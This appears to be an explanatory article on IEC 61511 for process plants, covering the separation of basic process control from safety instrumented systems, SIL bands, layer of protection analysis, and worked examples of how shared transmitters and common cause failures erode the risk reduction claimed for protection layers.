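# Separating process control from safety systems under IEC 61511, and the factor-of-ten limit on credit for ordinary control software

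## How a process plant is controlled and protected

IEC 61511 is the international standard for the automatic safety systems of chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued it in 2003. These plants usually have one set of automatic equipment that runs the process from minute to minute, and another that does nothing until something goes wrong and then shuts the process down. IEC 61511 requires the safety equipment to be independent of the control equipment, and it allows an analyst to assume that ordinary control software makes an accident at most ten times rarer. Both rules are also relevant to AI controllers, meaning trained models whose outputs change valve positions, setpoints or control logic.

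### The control loop

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and a device that acts on the process. In a loop that controls the level of liquid in a tank, the sensor measures the level and the controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the operators want. If the level is too high, the controller closes the inlet valve a little. The level falls, the sensor measures the new level, and the controller adjusts the valve again. This cycle repeats for as long as the plant runs.

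A refinery has far too many control loops for a single controller. *Introductory Topics* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter of a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the usual arrangement, a distributed control system (DCS) made up of many coordinated controllers across the site. Each has a processor, input cards that receive signals from sensors, and output cards that send signals to valves and motors. A network connects the controllers to screens in the control room, where operators watch the process and change setpoints. Some plants use programmable logic controllers (PLCs) instead. These began as standalone units for single machines, but they have gained so much capacity that the distinction between a PLC and a DCS is no longer clear.

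The standard's term for the ordinary control system is the basic process control system (BPCS). It reads the process and the operators' commands and moves valves, pumps and heaters to keep the plant running as desired. It does not perform safety instrumented functions, the protective actions described in the next paragraphs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, defines the BPCS entirely by what it does, whatever technology it uses.

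### A safety function waits for a demand

Control systems handle ordinary disturbances. Some disturbances are too large or too sudden for them, and sometimes a stuck sensor or a programming error in the control system causes the disturbance. The plant therefore has a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic solver (the controller that determines whether action is needed) and final elements (the valves or motor switches that carry out the action). Each specific protective action of the SIS is called a safety instrumented function (SIF).

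Lundteigen describes a typical SIF in *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026). A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and the logic solver compares the reading with a "high high" limit, which is above the "high" limit that sounds an alarm. When the pressure passes the "high high" limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve. That valve changes position, and the large shutdown valve closes. This puts the process in a safe state, and the SIF leaves it there rather than steering the pressure back to a setpoint as a control loop would.

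A demand is an occasion on which a protective function must act. Years may pass between demands, and until the next one, a shutdown valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one. Control loops mostly don't have this problem, because a control valve that sticks soon upsets production and somebody notices.

Engineers deal with hidden faults in two main ways. The first is fail-safe design. For example, a spring closes the shutdown valve if the valve loses its electrical power or air supply, so these faults cause a shutdown instead of a hidden loss of protection. This design also causes occasional unnecessary shutdowns. The second is the proof test, a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden. To test a pressure transmitter, for example, technicians isolate it from the process, pressurise its tubing to the trip limit, and confirm that the logic solver registers the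 reading and sets its output.

### The layers of protection

The SIS is one of several protection layers. A protection layer is any independent means of preventing or limiting a hazardous event. Lundteigen traces a pressure build-up through the layers in order, roughly as follows.

1. The design of the process may absorb the disturbance, for instance because the vessel can withstand the extra pressure.
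2. The BPCS tries to bring the pressure back to normal.
3. An alarm sounds, and an operator intervenes.
4. The SIS shuts down the affected part of the process.
5. A mechanical relief valve opens under the pressure itself, with no electronics, and releases gas to the flare, where it burns.
6. If gas escapes anyway, detectors find the leak, and an emergency shutdown system stops the whole plant and removes sources of ignition.
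7. Dikes and other passive barriers contain spills, and then firefighting, evacuation and emergency response limit the harm.

The first five layers prevent the release and the rest limit its consequences. The order varies somewhat between plants. Layers 2 and 3 are not fully independent because, as Lundteigen points out, an operator who responds to an alarm often relies on the control system for both information and the means to act.

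### Putting numbers on a layer

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a layer fails to act when the plant needs it. Its inverse is the risk reduction factor, the number of times rarer the layer makes the hazardous event. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a SIF with a PFD of 0.005. It fails on one demand in 200. If demands arrive once a year, the hazardous event happens on average once in 200 years, and the risk reduction factor is 200. In general:

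hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is given as an average because a hidden fault becomes more likely the longer a device goes without a test. Suppose a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per year, and a perfect test every T years finds and clears them. At time t after a test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about λt, as long as λt is small. The average over the interval is about λT/2. With λ = 0.02 and a test every year, the PFD is about 0.01. Testing the same valve every two years doubles the PFD.

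PFD makes sense for a function that seldom acts. The standards define low-demand operation as no more than about one demand a year. In continuous operation, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal running, so a dangerous failure leads to a hazard without anything else going wrong. The right measure there is the number of dangerous failures per hour. High-demand operation, with more than one demand a year, uses the same measure because every accident still requires the function to fail, so accidents cannot be more frequent than its dangerous failures. The dividing line of one demand a year is partly a convention, and Lundteigen suggests the choice may have been pragmatic.

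A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a SIF must be. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. The grade applies to each function, not to the SIS as a whole.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
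| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 1 in continuous operation covers dangerous failure rates from one per million hours to just under one per 100,000 hours. At 8,760 hours a year, that is between one failure in about 114 years and one in about 11 years.

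SIL 1 is the lowest level, and IEC 61511 does not apply to functions that need less. SIL 4 is the highest. Under the standard, designers should avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain for decades. Process plants seldom need it because they spread the risk reduction over several layers. Lundteigen finds that SIL 1 and SIL 2 are often sufficient, with SIL 3 rarer. Railway signalling uses SIL 4 because a single system provides nearly all the risk reduction.

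### Random and systematic failure

A calculated PFD covers only random failures, which occur when hardware wears out, corrodes or breaks. Nobody can say when a given transmitter will fail, but a large population of transmitters fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in the calculation.

A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, software or maintenance. If an engineer enters a trip limit in the wrong units, the function will fail on every demand that falls between the right limit and the wrong one, and a new logic solver running the same program will fail in the same way. Only a change to the design or the procedure removes the fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be predicted", and that their failure rates cannot be calculated statistically. All software errors are systematic, since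 programs don't wear out.

For this reason, a SIL sets the amount of spare hardware a function needs and the rigour required of its software development, procedures and tools, as well as a band of probabilities. A SIF with a calculated PFD of 0.005 falls within the SIL 2 band, but it must also meet these other requirements to reach SIL 2.

Systematic errors can also lead to common cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more things the analyst had counted as independent. For example, two controllers running the same faulty program can fail together.

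### IEC 61511 and IEC 61508

The requirements behind the SIL grades come from IEC 61508, an older and more general standard that the IEC first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers use it to develop and certify products such as logic solvers and transmitters. IEC 61511 is its version for the process industries, used by plant owners and the engineering companies that assemble safety systems from those products. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of IEC 61511 part 1, covers oil and gas, chemicals, non-nuclear power stations, paper, medicines, food and drink. It applies from the first hazard assessment until the safety system is taken out of service.

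The standards divide software in a similar way. An engineer who configures a safety function in one of the restricted languages of industrial controllers, such as ladder diagrams, follows IEC 61511. Anyone who writes the software built into a device, or programs a safety function in a general-purpose language such as C++, has to follow the software part of IEC 61508.

The second edition of IEC 61511-1 replaced the 2003 text in February 2016 and, among other changes, expanded the requirements on the BPCS as a protection layer. The IEC amended it in August 2017. The amended edition remains in force and is the one included in the full set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) published in February. The general standard, IEC 61508, is closer to being revised. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in a standards tracker, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition of part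 1.

Neither standard is law in itself. Norway's offshore regulator refers companies to both, but the country's directorate for onshore industry does not, so onshore companies can choose whether to use them. Any government process safety rules take precedence over the standards.

### Layer of protection analysis and the overfill example

To decide how dependable a SIF must be, an analyst has to know how much the other layers already contribute. The usual method in the process industries is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. It starts from an initiating event, the failure or error that sets a hazardous sequence going, and multiplies:

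frequency of hazardous event = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Each PFD belongs to one independent layer. A layer's credit is the risk reduction factor that the analyst may claim for it. If several initiating events can lead to the same accident, the analyst does the multiplication for each, adds the results, and compares the total with a tolerable frequency. In Lundteigen's example, a tank would burst from overpressure once in 833 years with the layers already in place, but the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. Adding one more SIF with a PFD of 0.05, in the SIL 1 range, reduces the frequency to once in about 16,700 years.

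The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are rough because many companies take the frequencies of initiating events from standard values based on expert judgement and operating experience. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

In a second example, with illustrative numbers, the control system itself causes the trouble. A vessel holds flammable liquid, and a control loop in the BPCS regulates its level through a valve on the feed line. The loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. For example, the level transmitter may stick at a low reading, so the controller keeps the feed valve open while the vessel fills. If nothing else stops the filling, the liquid overflows and its vapour may catch fire. The company will tolerate such an overfill 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The layers together must therefore reduce the risk by a factor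 of 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000, so their PFDs must multiply to 0.001 or less.

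## What the standard requires to be kept separate, and why

In the overfill example, the layers give a combined factor of 1,000 only if the fault that starts the filling leaves the other layers working. Suppose the plant saves money by connecting one level transmitter to both the level controller and the high-level trip. If that transmitter sticks at a low reading, the trip never detects the high level that the controller is causing. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance on the 2003 edition uses nearly the same case to explain why the two systems normally have separate sensors.

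The rules meant to prevent this are in clause 11.2 of IEC 61511-1.

### The separation clauses

Clause 11.2.4 sets the basic rule. If a company does not intend to qualify its BPCS to IEC 61511, it must make the SIS separate and independent from the BPCS "to the extent that the safety integrity of the ...". Safety integrity is the dependability that SILs measure. *BPCS Requirements*, a collection of the standard's control-system clauses on Scribd, gives this 2016 wording.

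The clause lets companies build and manage the BPCS itself to the safety standard, and some have done so. Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC committee for the standard and runs the consultancy Kenexis, discussed clause 11 on the firm's podcast in 2025 and saw virtually no reason to choose this option. Operators change setpoints all the time, and every change would need the same approvals and paperwork as a change to a safety system.

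Clause 11.2.2 covers equipment inside the SIS that performs no safety function. If hardware or software can harm a SIF, either in normal operation or when it fails, it counts as part of the SIS and must meet the requirements of the highest SIL among the functions it can affect. Marszal's example is a shutdown valve with limit switches, which detect whether the valve is fully open or fully closed. Engineers often program the logic solver to sound an alarm when the valve's position doesn't match the command. The alarm isn't part of the SIF, but if a fault in it could disable a SIL 2 function, engineers have to design and test it as SIL 2 equipment. To avoid this, they keep the alarm's wiring and page of logic separate from those of the trip, so that no fault in the alarm can stop the valve from closing.

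Clause 11.2.9 requires the designer to consider every dependency between the SIS and the BPCS, and between the SIS and the other protection layers, but it does not itself prohibit any of them. For the overfill vessel, the designer would have to check whether the trip and the level loop share a power supply, and whether the high-level alarm passes through the controller that may have caused the overfill.

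Clause 11.2.10 comes closest to a ban on sharing devices. The SIS may not use a BPCS device whose failure could both create a demand on a SIF and stop the SIF from responding, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The stuck level transmitter is a clear example. Kenexis gives another, in which a single flow transmitter controls the flow through the tubes of a fired heater and also shuts off the fuel gas when the flow is too low. If the small pipes connecting the transmitter to the process freeze, its reading stops changing. If an operator then lowers the setpoint slightly, the controller keeps closing the valve because the flow reading never falls. The trip leaves the burners on because it uses the same reading, which still looks normal.

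According to exida's *Why sharing components between SIS BPCS is not a good idea*, the failure of a shared device more often than not places a demand on the SIS and makes the SIS less reliable at the same time. The 2003 guidance allows a single shared sensor or valve only if its self-diagnostics make undetected dangerous failures rare enough and the SIS can still reach a safe state in time. It describes meeting these conditions as difficult in practice even at SIL 1. At SIL 2 and above, the SIS will normally need its own sensors and valves.

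### A test of function

None of these clauses requires an air gap or a minimum distance between cabinets. Under the 2003 guidance, physical separation may be unnecessary if neither a failure of the BPCS nor its operation, maintenance or modification can dangerously affect the SIS. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the 2003 standard similarly defines adequate independence for non-safety functions inside the SIS to mean that neither a failure of those functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF.

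The two systems can exchange data. Operators need to see on their screens that a trip has acted or that a shutdown valve has closed. A connection can also improve safety. For example, the SIS can pass its level reading to the BPCS through an isolator, which keeps electrical faults on the BPCS side from travelling back. The BPCS can then compare that reading with its own, and a growing difference between the two reveals a faulty transmitter before a demand occurs.

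The systems can also share a device if a BPCS failure cannot compromise the SIF. For example, the controller normally moves a shared valve through a positioner, which regulates the air supplied to the actuator. Engineers can put a solenoid valve between the positioner and the actuator and connect it directly to the SIS. When the SIS trips, the solenoid valve cuts off the air and a spring closes the shared valve, whatever the controller is commanding.

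This arrangement protects against a faulty controller, as the notes to clause 11.2.4 require, but not against a jammed valve. If the feed valve jams open while regulating the level, the vessel overfills and the SIS cannot close the valve to stop it. Clause 11.2.10 applies to this case. A designer therefore has to check separately what happens if the control system fails and what happens if the shared part fails.

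How separate the wiring needs to be depends on how the trip works. With a fail-safe trip, a cut wire causes a shutdown. Other trips need power to act, so a technician who disconnects one of their wires by mistake can disable the safety function without anyone noticing. For these trips, the 2003 guidance suggests separate cables and junction boxes for the SIS. Wiring for both types can usually share cable trays.

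### What independence must preserve

A SIF must sense the dangerous condition, decide to act, and act. A BPCS failure must therefore not corrupt the reading the SIS uses, stop its logic solver, or hold its final element in the wrong position. The logic solver can be vulnerable even when it has its own hardware, because a faulty control system may flood the connection between them with messages. The 2016 standard requires engineers to confirm, before the SIS goes into service, that it communicates properly in abnormal conditions such as a data overload.

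The trip settings and logic of the safety instrumented system (SIS) must also stay correct. A high-level trip with perfect hardware is useless if somebody has set its limit above the top of the vessel. Under the 2003 text, the operator interface must not allow changes to the SIS program, and engineers' access to the program needs security protection. Sensors that accept remote commands must be write-protected unless a safety review allows otherwise. The text also limits forcing, which means overriding a measured or calculated value by hand. Engineers may not build forcing into the program or operating procedures. Forcing a signal during maintenance while the SIS stays in service requires written procedures and access controls, and the system must announce the forcing or sound an alarm, as appropriate.

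Some plants have to send settings to the SIS. In a batch plant, which makes different products in the same vessel, the right trip limit can depend on the recipe. The operator may select the recipe through the control system, so a wrong selection could give the SIS the wrong limit. The 2016 standard requires systems, equipment or procedures to confirm that the SIS has received the correct information. One way is to let the BPCS write only to a few specified variables.

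A bypass temporarily disables a SIF, for example so that technicians can test a sensor or operators can start a pump that a low-flow trip would otherwise keep stopped. Kenexis identifies bypasses and resets (which let the process restart after a trip) as the two items that plants routinely send from the BPCS to the SIS. If a fault in the BPCS switches on a bypass signal and the SIS accepts it, the SIF is disabled even though every part of it still works. Under a note in the 2003 standard, a BPCS becomes safety-related if its failure could interfere with the SIS in this way.

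The 2003 text requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure to tell operators that a bypass is on. Marszal describes a newer practice of putting a dedicated SIS screen in the shift supervisor's office. Operators can still see the state of the SIS from their usual desks, but they have to go to the supervisor for a bypass. It is better still to design the system so that operators don't need a bypass and can't forget to remove one. For the pump, the SIS can ignore low flow for perhaps 30 seconds after somebody presses the start button, then stop the pump if no flow has developed.

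Finally, people must be able to shut the process down if the SIS itself fails. Clause 11.2.8 therefore requires a manual means, such as an emergency stop button, of moving the final elements independently of the logic solver. On a later Kenexis episode, Marszal traced this requirement to a story he heard from Vic Maggioli, a former DuPont engineer who chaired the US committee behind a forerunner of IEC 61511. Marszal warns that the story may be partly apocryphal. In the story, set in the 1980s, water from an overflowing toilet dripped into the cabinets that housed a plant's safety controller on the floor below. The controller failed with all its outputs switched on, so the shutdown valves stayed in their running positions. The water also disrupted the control system, which began opening and closing valves. Engineers eventually stopped the plant by tearing out wires to cut power to the shutdown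 valves.

A switch between the logic solver's output and the valve would have done the same job. A button that sends a shutdown command to the logic solver would not have, whether it was on the control-room screen or a physical button wired to the logic solver's input. Many plants nevertheless rely on such buttons. The clause permits this because its requirement applies "unless otherwise directed" by the safety requirements specification, the document that sets out what the SIS must do. The company doesn't have to justify the exception, but Marszal recommends recording the reasons. Sometimes the reason is a good one, as with an overspeeding turbine, which may destroy itself in under a second, too quickly for any operator to help.

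He also accepts the BPCS as the manual means, for instance by closing a fuel gas control valve from the operator's screen. This is reasonable if only the SIS has failed, but much less useful if the BPCS caused the emergency, as in the overfill example.

According to Marszal, the next edition will drop the words about independence from the logic solver and do little more than suggest considering a shutdown switch. He argues that modern safety controllers detect this type of output failure and shut the plant down themselves. That is a good answer to the flooding story, but it depends on the diagnostics working, whereas a hardwired switch does not.

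### Five reasons for separation

*Integrated and Separate?* (2017), the 61508 Association's guidance for companies that buy and run control and safety systems, lists five reasons for separating the SIS from the BPCS. The examples below come from several sources.

1. Separation reduces common cause and systematic failures and limits the effect of BPCS failures on the SIS. If one valve serves for both control and shutdown and it jams, the SIS has nothing left to close. Separate systems also often come from different suppliers with different design teams, so they are less likely to contain the same design error.
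2. It keeps the BPCS easy to change, maintain, test and document. Engineers modify control systems far more often than safety systems. With separate systems, they can retune a level loop without treating the work as a change to the high-level trip.
3. It makes the SIS easier to validate and assess. An assessor can simulate a high level, watch the shutdown valve close, and check the result against a specification that covers only the SIS. If the trip runs among hundreds of control loops, the assessor also has to establish that none of them can interfere with it.
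4. It supports access control and cyber security, so that changes to BPCS functions or data do not affect the SIS. For example, a control engineer who logs in to edit a display shouldn't be able to alter a trip limit by mistake, and neither should an intruder who has stolen that engineer's password.
5. It reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are properly designed and managed. A plant with its own transmitter for the high-level trip doesn't have to work out how often a shared one would cause an overfill and hide it.

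The 2003 guidance gave only four reasons for separation. It omitted cyber security and the saving in analysis, and its point about access concerned limits on programming the BPCS where a company had combined it with the SIS.

The reasons justify different degrees of separation. The first is about preventing accidents, which a well-designed shared system might also do. The second, third and fifth are mostly about cost and effort, and they justify separation even when a combined design would be equally safe.

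### What changed between 2003 and 2016

The 2016 edition kept the structure of these clauses but reworded several of them.

| Clause | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2.2 | Anything in the SIS that can harm a SIF must meet the highest SIL | It must meet the highest SIL of any SIF it can affect |
| 11.2.4 | The BPCS must be separate and independent, so far as the SIS's functional integrity requires | The SIS must be separate and independent from the BPCS, so far as its safety integrity requires |
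| 11.2.8 | Manual shutdown independent of the logic solver, unless the specification directs otherwise | Same requirement |
| 11.2.9 | The design must consider dependencies with the BPCS and other layers | Same requirement |
| 11.2.10 | No control use of a SIF device whose failure would cause a demand, unless analysis shows acceptable risk | No SIS use of a BPCS device whose failure may cause both a demand and a dangerous failure of the SIF, with the same exception |

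The 2003 wording of clause 11.2.4 placed a design requirement on the BPCS, a system that the company had chosen not to build to the standard. The 2016 wording instead requires the designers of the SIS, whose work the rest of the standard already governs, to protect the SIS from whatever the BPCS may do. The finished plant may look the same under either wording, because separation is mutual. The change from "functional integrity" to "safety integrity" also ties the requirement to the SIL, for which the standard has numerical targets.

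The 2016 edition narrowed the condition in clause 11.2.10. In the 2003 edition, the condition was met if the shared device's failure would cause a demand, and only a note mentioned the danger that the SIF might be unable to respond. The 2016 edition made this danger part of the condition.

The 2003 and 2016 rules differ in how they treat redundant sensors. Suppose a vessel has three level transmitters, the SIS trips the feed when any two of them read high, and the BPCS controls the level from one of the three. If that one sticks low, the controller overfills the vessel, but the other two can still trip the feed. The 2003 rule required an analysis because the failure causes a demand. Read literally, the 2016 rule does not, because the failure leaves the SIF able to act. The designer must still consider the dependency under clauses 11.2.4 and 11.2.9, because with one transmitter stuck, both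 of the others must work for the SIS to trip.

The committee does not seem to have considered any of this a major change. The IEC's 2020 technical report on the changes between editions has headings under clause 11 for fault tolerance, security, safety manuals, fault response and field communications, but none for separation.

### Does "to the extent that" leave too much to judgement?

Marszal, who helps write the standard, objects to the wording of clause 11.2.4. He regards it as backpedalling because the first clause to require separation qualifies that requirement in the same sentence. He also finds the note on shared devices ambiguous, so a company that wants to save the price of a transmitter can convince itself that sharing one compromises nothing.

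A fixed rule requiring physical separation would miss some dangerous arrangements and ban some useful ones. Two controllers in separate buildings would satisfy it even if one could bypass the other's trips over a data link. A strict version would ban the link that lets the BPCS compare sensor readings and find hidden faults. Fixed rules also become outdated. Clause 11.2.8, for example, still has a requirement that Marszal attributes to the controllers of the 1980s. A fixed rule would be easier to check, however, because an inspector can see whether there are two transmitters but has to read an analysis to judge whether one is enough.

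Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of training slides, lists flexibility and the need to justify decisions with objective information among the benefits of goal-based standards. Its list of drawbacks includes the extra effort and users having to decide how much risk to tolerate. The extra effort favours separation, because a second transmitter often costs less than proving that the plant can do without it. A textbook chapter on combined designs, in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, notes that the analysis needed to justify a combined design can be extensive and usually ends in complete separation.

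This only works if the analysis describes the real plant, and Marszal has seen many that did not. At one refinery, consultants had assumed a full test of the shutdown valves every six months, but the plant shut down only once every four years. The valves turned out to have enough redundancy for the longer interval. Elsewhere, engineers had claimed credit for sensors that report their own faults, but the logic solver was not programmed to act on those reports. An analysis of a shared device could easily go wrong in the same ways, with worse results, because one failure can both start the accident and remove the protection.

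The objection is therefore strongest where the standard allows an exception without requiring evidence, as clause 11.2.8 does. It is weaker for clause 11.2.10, which identifies the dangerous combination and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to share the device. Clause 11.2.4 falls in between. Its goal is sound and engineers can check many hardware failures against it, but it has no procedure for showing that a software error in the BPCS cannot reach the SIS. Since nobody can calculate a rate for such errors, a company that uses "to the extent that" to justify a shared controller is relying largely on engineering judgement.

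## How shared parts and shared causes defeat separation

If a single part or cause can disable two layers, accidents may be many times more frequent than a layer of protection analysis predicts. The overfill example illustrates how large the error can be.

### One transmitter in two layers

The vessel's level loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the company tolerates 0.0001 overfills a year. Suppose the plant has two further layers. One is a second control layer with its own level sensor and controller, which stops the feed pump when the level gets too high. It has a PFD of 0.1, or a risk reduction factor of 10. The other is a SIF that closes a shutdown valve in the feed line, with a PFD of 0.01, or a factor of 100. On paper they meet the target exactly:

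0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overfills per year

Now suppose the SIF uses the level loop's transmitter instead of having its own. This transmitter causes 0.02 of the loop's 0.1 dangerous failures a year, and the controller and control valve cause the other 0.08. When the transmitter sticks at a low reading, the SIF cannot detect the overfill, so for these failures its PFD is 1:

transmitter failures: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002 overfills per year

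other failures: 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00008 overfills per year

The stuck transmitter alone leads to twenty times as many overfills as the company tolerates. With the other failures included, the total is about 0.0021 overfills a year, or one in about 480 years instead of one in 10,000.

Across all failures of the level loop, the SIF now fails about 21% of the time, so it makes overfills about 5 times rarer rather than 100 times. A more reliable shutdown valve or logic solver would hardly help, because the 0.002 overfills a year would remain even if both were perfect. The analyst's PFD of 0.01 may be a fair average for the SIF's hardware, but it does not apply to demands caused by a fault in that same hardware. The analysis that clause 11.2.10 requires for such sharing would therefore show an unacceptable risk.

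### Two transmitters of the same model

The obvious repair is to give the SIF its own transmitter. If the plant buys the same model for both jobs, spare parts and training are simpler, but both transmitters have the same weaknesses. Reliability engineers describe this with a beta factor, the share of a device's failures that hit both devices. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability calculations, describes the beta factor as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. The model splits the failure rate λ of one device into independent failures and common cause failures:

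λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

β = λ_ccf / λ

With a beta factor of 5%, 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 failures a year affect both transmitters, so the SIF does not stop them. The second control layer stops nine in ten of these, leaving 0.0001 overfills a year, which is the company's whole target. The level loop's other failures, for which the layers' risk reductions can still be multiplied, add almost another 0.0001. The total is about twice what the company tolerates.

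| Level measurement for the SIF | Failures per year that disable the SIF as they occur | Overfills per year, all causes | Multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own transmitter, no shared causes | 0 | 0.00010 | 1 |
| Own transmitter, β = 1% | 0.0002 | 0.00012 | 1.2 |
| Own transmitter, β = 5% | 0.001 | 0.00020 | 2 |
| Own transmitter, β = 15% | 0.003 | 0.00040 | 4 |
| The level loop's transmitter | 0.02 | 0.0021 | 21 |

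These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that every dangerous transmitter failure is a stuck low reading and that a shared cause makes both transmitters fail before anyone can react. In practice, one transmitter may fail weeks before the other, and comparing their readings might reveal the failure. An operator might also notice the vessel filling. These effects would make the true risk lower. But the assumption that the second control layer shares nothing with the failed loop is optimistic, because both are functions of one control system.

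Sharing between the two protection layers does similar damage. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes the general case of two barriers. Let q_cc be the chance that a common cause defeats both when needed, and q₁ and q₂ their chances of failing independently otherwise. Then:

chance that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

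For the second control layer and the SIF, q₁ × q₂ is 0.001, a combined factor of 1,000. If a common cause defeats both on one demand in 200, the factor falls to about 170.

Much therefore depends on the beta factor, which takes considerable judgement to choose. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives a usual range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with larger values if the devices share their environment, design or maintenance. A method by Humphreys scores the equipment in eight categories and adds up the points. In the version that *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) reproduces, the worst score in every category gives a beta factor of 30%, and the best gives 0.1%.

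Field data suggest that engineers have underestimated common cause failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggested a beta factor of 15% for process transmitters, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 reliability handbook. For shutdown valves they suggested 12% instead of 5%. Their values for all seven equipment groups were more than twice those in the handbook.

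The transmitter figure is based on only nine events, involving 32 failures, and the number of events varied greatly between installations. It also comes mostly from safety equipment, so it may not apply when one of the two transmitters serves the BPCS. A beta factor of exactly 15% is therefore hard to defend, but so is a value of 1% chosen only because the transmitters have separate housings. SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) has since updated the common cause values using more operating experience.

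### How one cause reaches several layers

A common cause failure needs both a root cause, such as a calibration mistake, and what Hauge and colleagues call a coupling factor, which exposes several devices to that cause. If the same technician calibrates every level transmitter on a vessel, one misunderstanding can make all of them wrong. Nobody can eliminate every root cause, so it helps to look for the coupling factors as well.

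The process itself can be a shared cause of failure. Marszal gives the example of a control transmitter and an alarm transmitter with separate connections to the same pipe, where whatever plugs one connection can plug the other at about the same time. In the Norwegian data, technicians found clogged tubing on three neighbouring pressure transmitters within a few weeks. Low temperatures made two flow transmitters unstable at the same time. Plugging can also disable layers that use different technology, because material that blocks an SIS sensor may also block a relief valve.

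Power, air and hydraulic supplies also connect devices that look separate on a drawing. On one Norwegian installation, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. A single hydraulic unit powered all of them, and some air had probably remained in its lines after a recent overhaul. Hauge and colleagues recommend treating such a unit as a failure source in its own right. It can go straight into the calculation, like the shared transmitter above, leaving the beta factor for causes that affect separate parts.

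A complete loss of electrical power trips a fail-safe SIF. For devices that don't go to a safe state when they lose power, the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a supplementary supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect the loss.

A design error affects every copy of a device. Two transmitters with the same faulty firmware (built-in software) can give the same wrong reading. Buying from different manufacturers reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if both devices use a measuring principle that doesn't suit the process. In one of the Norwegian events, nine level transmitters gave wrong readings for this reason. Changes in liquid density also caused many level transmitters to drift. In another event, four flow transmitters failed because the designers had assumed a higher flow than the pipe carried.

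Networks, operator screens and bypass tools can connect layers whose sensors and valves are separate. If a screen freezes, operators may miss both a rising level and its alarm. Marszal warns against using a single switch to bypass several devices, because leaving it on too long keeps all of them disabled. Similarly, a mistake made on a shared engineering workstation can affect both systems.

Maintenance is perhaps the hardest coupling factor to avoid, since few plants have separate maintenance crews for each layer. The Norwegian installations had five pressure transmitters with unclear measuring principles and incorrect calibration, and three more with the measuring range set backwards. A technician who tests the control loop and the SIF on the same day can use the same inaccurate gauge on both, or leave both disconnected by mistake, and both layers then stay faulty until the next test.

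Testing layers at the same time also makes them more likely to fail together, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two layers each develop hidden faults at a rate λ, and technicians test both every T years. Each layer has an average PFD of about λT/2, so multiplying the averages gives λ²T²/4. However, each layer is most likely to have a hidden fault just before its test, and the two tests coincide. The chance that both have failed at time t after a test is about λ²t², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval, a third higher than the product of the averages. If technicians test the layers alternately, half an interval apart, the average falls to 5λ²T²/24, slightly below the product. This reduction is small compared with the effect of a shared transmitter, but alternating the tests is an easy way to get it.

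### What clause 9.4 requires

Clause 9.4 of IEC 61511 deals with all these paths. It requires an assessment of common cause failures, common mode failures (in which devices fail in the same way) and dependent failures, a wider term that includes one failure leading to another. The company must make sure that such failures, whether shared between protection layers or between a layer and the BPCS, are sufficiently unlikely compared with the integrity the protection layers need. The assessment must cover how independent and physically separate the layers are, whether they use different technology, and what common causes exist.

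The clause gives no number for "sufficiently", but the company can use the target frequency. For the overfill vessel, it can estimate how often a shared cause would lead to an overfill and compare that estimate with the target of 0.0001 a year.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that the team may not be able to recognise common causes during the first hazard analysis, because the protection system's design is not yet finished. The team then has to return to the question later. According to Kenexis, many companies do this in a smaller meeting of instrument and control specialists after the layer of protection analysis. They check each credited layer in every accident scenario that relies on it.

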